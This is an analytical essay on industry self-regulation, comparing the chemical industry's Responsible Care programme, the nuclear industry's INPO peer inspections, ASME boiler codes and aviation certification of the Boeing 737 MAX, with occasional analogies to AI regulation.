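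Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. In the simplest comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme made pollution worse, but more confident that it did not help.

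The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

These results are hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If those that struggled with pollution joined to get help, their slow progress would reflect who joined rather than what the programme did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this with a method called instrumental variables, using reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana. If the pressure in New Jersey affected the Louisiana plant in no other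 way, the researchers could attribute a change in that plant's emissions to the programme.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. An earlier draft found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis.

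According to the draft, members' air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. The 15.9% reflects the researchers' estimate that members would have done even better outside the programme, not a rise in members' emissions. This estimate depends heavily on their method, which could mislead if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. They tested for this kind of problem, but the size of the harm is still much less certain than the lack of any clear benefit.

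### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Membership cut the likelihood of such accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. But the estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The benefit may have been limited to the programme's early years, or other companies may have caught up.

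Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that members kept the promise that saved them money, which was to prevent accidents. Accidents are expensive because of lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by being more careful. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the company may get nothing in return if the law doesn't limit the chemical. Companies have some reason to follow a safety rule that saves them money, even without inspectors.

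### Adding outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, tightened the programme after the criticism. It had introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. In 2002 it approved mandatory certification by outsiders. Members had to get their first certificate between 2005 and 2007 and renew it every three years.

The industry still wrote the standard, but third parties now certified compliance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' plants, 821 in total, before and after the change and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136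 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and a 2013 draft of the emissions study had reported lower pollution after certification. But the published evidence gives little reason to think that certification made the programme effective.

Responsible Care certificates covered a company's management system, much as ISO 42001 certificates do for AI. The program set no pollution targets, so auditors could not fail a company for missing one. Checking procedures can still help, and some studies have found that plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their pollution. But adding outside audits to Responsible Care without requiring specific results seems to have changed little.

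### Inspection by other nuclear operators

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. INPO writes standards for running a plant, and its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant to check whether it meets them. In the 1980s INPO rated plants on a scale whose worst score was 5.

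INPO keeps its reviews private but makes sure the people in charge hear the results. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to highly critical peer review and active participation by top executives from every American nuclear station. INPO has reportedly shown the assembled chief executives one another's ratings, and the industry's own insurer has reportedly considered the ratings when setting premiums. A bad rating could therefore cost a company money and embarrass its chief executive in front of other executives whose businesses depended on his plant.

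The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the same plants and can shut them down. Unlike a chemical company in the 1990s, a nuclear operator that ignored its industry's standards was still subject to inspection by a powerful regulator.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's methods are easiest to see at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they failed for years. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described this history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

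INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the worst rating, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers reacted so defensively to the results that INPO sent a special follow-up letter. In April 1986 a team returned to check progress, and Pate met the chief executive privately. The rating improved only to 4 that autumn.

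The regulator, the NRC, was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' mistakes, and in November its chairman met the company's chief executive. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Employees and contractors later told the company's investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and at least one described a time when everyone in the room was asleep.

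INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric in private for 27 months before the NRC ordered the shutdown, and the company's executives resisted their peers even after it. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's approach to managing its nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. INPO gave Peach Bottom the worst rating again in September. When its inspectors reported more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised that the company had just reorganised. This is evidence against Claims Journal's view that federal authority and costly penalties are not what makes INPO work, though that view may be true of companies whose executives care what their peers think.

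The shutdown gave INPO more leverage. The company asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers and, after resisting, let INPO see the records of the interviews about sleeping operators. By the time Austin wrote to the NRC, the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation and accepted full responsibility for its failures, though he insisted that Pate's letter raised no substantive new issues. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, more than a thousand times the 1986 fine.

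### Why the results differed

| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen? | The chemical trade association | An institute founded by nuclear operators |
| Who paid? | Member companies | Member companies |
| What made it binding? | Membership rules, with no expulsions by 2000 | Pressure from other chief executives, with the NRC behind it |
| Who adopted it? | About a tenth of companies, with a third of plants | Every American nuclear operator |
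| Who complied? | No evidence of faster pollution cuts; mixed evidence on accidents | Ratings are private; reliability rose |
| Who checked? | The companies themselves, then peers, then outside certifiers from 2005 | INPO's teams, and separately the NRC |

The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every operator had reason to fear that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants.

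Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but this was apparently not enough. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost of failing to regulate itself, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. The temptation grows with the number of companies. Suppose a company can spend $3 million on precautions that save its industry $100 million in expected losses. If 25 equal companies share the saving, each gains $4 million, so the precautions are worth buying even if no other company buys them. If 150 companies share it, each gains about $0.7 million, and the company is better off waiting for the others. A company as large as DuPont might still gain by acting alone, but most chemical companies were much smaller.

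Another weakness, according to King and Lenox, is that pollution threatened the chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which a trade association can protect with publicity instead of cleaner plants. A nuclear operator would find it much harder to explain away a meltdown.

Rees notes that regulation also limited economic competition between nuclear operators, so a company could share its best methods without losing customers to a rival. Frontier AI labs are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely.

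Rees thought the NRC also mattered, calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. INPO did not need to do this often for the threat to be credible. The SEC likewise backs FINRA.

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill also saw self-policing as an addition to government oversight. It concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that offshore oil companies would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective oversight, but that oversight alone was not enough. The commission asked whether the oil industry could create a body like INPO, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

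King later studied successful programmes and, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists three things they have in common: pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. INPO had all three, if inspectors from other operators count as impartial. Because an accident at one plant could hurt every operator, they had a reason to be strict, but also a reason to keep bad news inside the industry.

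### Private ratings and weak evidence

People who lived near Peach Bottom could not read the rating that INPO gave the plant after its December 1985 inspection. Staff may admit mistakes more readily when neither newspapers nor opposing lawyers will see what they say, but secrecy also makes a lenient inspection hard to detect. The NRC's own assessment of Peach Bottom in June 1986 offers some reassurance that INPO was not lenient there, because it also criticised the managers' defensive attitude. For most plants, outsiders have to take INPO's word that operators follow its standards.

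The usual evidence for INPO's success is the industry's capacity factor, the electricity plants generate as a share of what they would generate if they always ran at full power. Claims Journal reports that it rose from about 60% one year after the Three Mile Island accident to above 90% by 2010. The starting point was unusually low because operators had to modify their plants after the accident. Better regulation and decades of experience probably also contributed to the rise. From the late 1990s, many owners sold their power in competitive markets, which gave them a stronger financial reason to keep their reactors running.

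A high capacity factor is some evidence that a plant is safe, because sudden shutdowns are often a sign of trouble, but it does not measure the chance of a meltdown. The oil spill commission describes how BP was misled by a similar kind of evidence. The company reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. BP had concentrated on preventing individual injuries and neglected the less frequent failures that cause disasters.

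INPO's effect is also hard to isolate because every American nuclear operator joined, leaving no nonmembers to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemicals instead, since many chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care and had to report the same emissions as members.

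## Jointly written standards for boilers and aircraft

For about a century, American boiler makers have worked to a code that they helped write and that most states have made law, and they have had to satisfy an outside inspector. Aircraft makers also help write the standards for their products, but Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX's design on the regulator's behalf. Two new 737 MAX airliners then crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

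### From Brockton to a national code

In the decade after 1880, more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, so at least one in 500 exploded in an average year. Owners were also running them at higher pressure, typically 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, was the first to do much about boiler failures. It pressed for inspections, and in 1888 it drew up construction standards. The boiler makers' association adopted them a year later, as Brennan recounts in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But no law required factory owners to buy boilers that met the standards.

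On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. After another explosion in Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action in his inaugural address. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules drafted a brief set of rules, one of which limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi. Accounts differ on the date of the rules, from 1907 to 1909, and on who set up the board. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body founded in 1880, while ASME's *Engineering History* credits the state. Ohio passed its own boiler law in 1911.

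That year ASME formed a committee to write a code that every state could use. Brennan lists eight members: two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors, a mechanical engineer and the chairman, John A. Stevens, who had served on the Massachusetts board. Only two of the eight made boilers, and the insurance engineer came from an industry that paid when weak boilers exploded.

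Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, protested in 1914 against "state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition of the code, 114 pages long, came out in 1915.

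No public official represented the states on the first committee. In 1921, ASME gave the states' inspectors the right to appoint a member, according to the National Board, which those inspectors had founded. By the definition used here, the code became clearly joint only then. Before that, private experts with different interests wrote it, and each state could accept or reject it.

### Twenty-two stamps

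States and cities had their own boiler rules, and their own stamps to show that a boiler met them. C.E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, recalled seeing a boiler with 22 stamps. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single code, because a factory could then build one design and sell it in many states. OpenAI has a similar reason to favour nearly identical state laws on AI.

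ASME could not force anyone to follow the code. States and cities made it binding by incorporating it into their laws, but their inspectors still had to agree on what it meant and trust one another's work. In December 1919 Ohio's chief inspector, C.O. Myers, met six of his counterparts to set common qualifications and examinations for inspectors. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors dates its founding to this meeting in *Our First 100 Years*. Myers summed up the board's aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". California's 1925 rules required a score of 75% on the board's examination, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

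An inspector commissioned by the board examined a boiler during construction and signed the manufacturer's report on it. The boiler could then carry the board's stamp as well as ASME's. Participating states agreed to accept such boilers without adding their own requirements, as Engineered Systems' *Data Reports Preserving the Boiler Industry's Past and Registering the Future* explains. By 1924 the board had 338 commissioned inspectors, 75 manufacturers could register boilers with it, and 20,000 boilers bore its stamp.

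Buyers can't easily tell whether a boiler's plates are thick enough or its rivets sound, and they may discover a defect only when the boiler fails. The stamp showed them that a boiler met the standard. Where the law required the stamp, a manufacturer that cut corners risked losing the sale. This penalty was much more certain than a fine after an explosion because an inspector checked the boiler before it left the factory.

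Most states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote the code into law, though adoption was slow in places. According to the National Board, South Carolina passed a boiler law only after 2002, on the twentieth attempt. The board estimates that manufacturers register 90% of the boilers and pressure vessels made in North America. This is unusually good evidence of compliance, because an outsider has inspected each registered item.

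### What the explosion figures can show

The number of explosions the code prevented is much harder to measure. Even early counts of explosions disagree. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, gives the Hartford company's count of 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries in 1880, while ASME counts 159 explosions that year.

The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) explains that the Board counts "incidents" under its own definition and changed its reporting form in the early 1990s to get more consistent data. Because these modern figures measure something different, comparing them with the explosions of 1880 would reveal little about the code. A fair test would need a count made in the same way before and after 1915, divided by the number of boilers in use. Ideally, it would also compare states that adopted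 the code early with those that waited.

Boilers would probably have become safer even without the code. Steel plates replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900. In the 1930s manufacturers began to weld drums and examine the welds by X-ray, and reliable flame safety controls came onto the market. Some of these improvements are hard to separate from the code, since manufacturers could not certify welded drums until it set conditions for them.

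The Hartford company had also promoted inspection for almost 50 years before the code. Inspectors could now check boilers against a common set of requirements, which gave manufacturers a reason to meet them, so it is difficult to credit either the code or inspection alone.

A construction code also cannot stop an operator from letting a boiler run dry. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent In 2000* (2001) attributes almost 90% of the incidents that the National Board recorded in 2000 to human error. That figure might reflect the code's success, because human error would cause a larger share of accidents if badly built boilers had become rare.

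### How aviation turns a rule into evidence

Aviation law leaves much of the technical detail to documents that companies and officials write together. RTCA, a private non-profit organisation, runs committees in which volunteers from manufacturers, suppliers and aviation authorities draft standards by consensus. Its aircraft software standard, DO-178, dates from 1981, and the current version, DO-178C, from 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes an equivalent text.

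RTCA's documents get their force from the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A manufacturer that uses this means must follow the circular in all applicable respects. In Europe, a company can propose another method, but EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires it to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get the regulator's approval. Most companies presumably prefer a method that the regulator has already accepted.

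Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a computer that automatically lowers an aircraft's nose. A federal regulation on aircraft systems requires failures to be less likely the more harm they could do, but it doesn't explain how to write reliable software. The company first assesses what would happen if the function failed. The severity of the worst effect determines the software level, and DO-178C sets more objectives for the higher levels. Its requirements for testing the program's code are one example:

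| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Every statement, every outcome of each decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| Hazardous | B | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| Major | C | Every statement |
| Minor | D | No set share of the code |

For example, the program might lower the nose if the aircraft is flying slowly and the nose is too high. At level A, one test must make both conditions true and show that the program lowers the nose. A second test must make only the speed condition false, and a third only the angle condition, and each must show that the program doesn't lower the nose. The company keeps the results as evidence. It sends the FAA a plan at the start and a summary of the work at the end, and must provide other records on request.

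This chain has two weak points. If the company underestimates the harm a failure could do, it will test the software less thoroughly than it should. DO-178C also checks whether software meets its requirements, but those requirements may be unwise. A program that lowers the aircraft's nose because of one faulty sensor could pass every test if its requirements relied on that sensor. Another industry standard, ARP4754A from the engineering body SAE International, is meant to catch such mistakes by looking at how systems work together across the aircraft.

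### Company employees who act for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. Large manufacturers have units for this work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. The units' members are usually company employees, but they act for the FAA when they approve a test, a design document or a finished aircraft.

The FAA delegates because manufacturers have most of the experts. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe*, a View from the Wing blog post that favours delegation, says the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Most other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. An AI regulator modelled on aviation regulation, which Amodei proposed in 2026, would face a similar shortage of experts.

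Boeing pays the unit's members and influences their careers, but they must refuse approval when Boeing's work falls short, even if this delays an aircraft. The FAA therefore requires companies to protect them from undue pressure, and its own staff oversee them and check the most important items directly. At the time of the crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office was responsible for Boeing's other airliners as well as the 737.

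### What the reviews of the 737 MAX found

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was central to the crashes, automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests because the aircraft handled badly as it approached a stall. MCAS activated on both flights that crashed.

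The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. None of the FAA members had worked on the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found failures in what the FAA knew, what it checked and how independently Boeing's certification unit could work.

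Boeing based its safety assessment of MCAS on an early version of the requirements that covered only high speeds. The company added low speeds in the next revision, but did not update the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. Boeing also spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them updates of papers for the previous 737. Its hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The final pilots' manual left out information on MCAS that had been in the draft, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

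The review also questioned a calculation in Boeing's assessment. Boeing had classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", the level below catastrophic, so its probability could be at most one in ten million (10^-7). Boeing assumed a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. The system could then fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the target, since 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7. If such an assumption was wrong, it could make a system look a thousand times safer than it was. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing's approach was not standard in the industry.

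FAA engineers had limited opportunity to challenge such assumptions. The agency initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans and later handed over more. It also gave up the review of MCAS safety documents that it had at first kept for itself. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

They also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. The FAA's local office had already interviewed members and recorded a finding about this pressure. Members had to try to resolve questions inside the unit before going to the FAA, and had to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency's engineers. A House of Representatives committee found in a preliminary report that Boeing had been under immense financial pressure to compete, according to JURIST's *US House report faults Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX failures*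 (2020). That financial pressure gave managers a reason to discourage delays, and the unit's members were also Boeing employees.

The technical review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays well informed and closely involved.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's return to certification

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that changes an aircraft's flight path without the pilots' command, as MCAS did. The FAA approves new members of the companies' units, and companies may not interfere with the members' work. These changes addressed the lack of information and independence that the reviewers had found.

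It also created an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members but had not eliminated them. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay, for example. This kind of pressure is difficult to remove while the company remains the employer.

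The FAA separately took back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished 737 MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to give the job back to Boeing in 2023, and that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt. The case for the 787 rested on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, which stopped the plan.

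The next attempt was more careful, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates on alternating weeks from September 2025. The FAA (2026) announced in July that both had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and it let Boeing certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

This was a fairly good test of who should judge compliance, because the factory and the requirements stayed the same while the inspectors changed. But the FAA kept monitoring production during Boeing's weeks, and Boeing knew that government inspectors would return the following week. The results therefore show how company inspectors perform under close supervision. The FAA's announcement doesn't include the underlying figures.

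The test is less informative about the failure that caused the crashes. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The problem with MCAS was in the approved design, so the original 737 MAX was dangerous even when built correctly.

### A bad text or a bad judge?

The technical review of the 737 MAX points more to how Boeing and the FAA applied the standards than to manufacturers using their influence to weaken them, which would have been evidence against joint drafting. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the industry standard for looking at systems across the whole aircraft. The reviewers found that it contained guidance on safety assessment "that should have been used", but Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete function.

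Some of the rules were also inadequate. The FAA followed its procedure for certifying new versions of old aircraft, which did not require analysis of all the ways the changes might interact. FAA guidance supported Boeing's assumption that pilots would immediately correct the aircraft's trim, but the crews in the two accidents did not. The review warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe. But the FAA controlled these rules and guidance, so their faults are not good evidence against letting manufacturers help write standards.

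The line between writing a standard and judging compliance is less clear when the standard leaves important decisions to the person who applies it. An inspector can check whether a cast-iron boiler exceeds 25 psi by reading a number, but an aircraft examiner has to decide whether a company has anticipated every serious failure and judged its effects correctly. Manufacturers that help write a flexible standard and then judge their own compliance can exploit that flexibility without changing the text.

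The 737 MAX is therefore mainly evidence against letting industry judge compliance, but it is also a reason to be careful about how much discretion a joint standard allows. Boeing and the FAA already had guidance on designing systems that remain safe when one part fails. An independent engineer who applied it to the low-speed version of MCAS could have asked why the function could not compare readings from more than one sensor.
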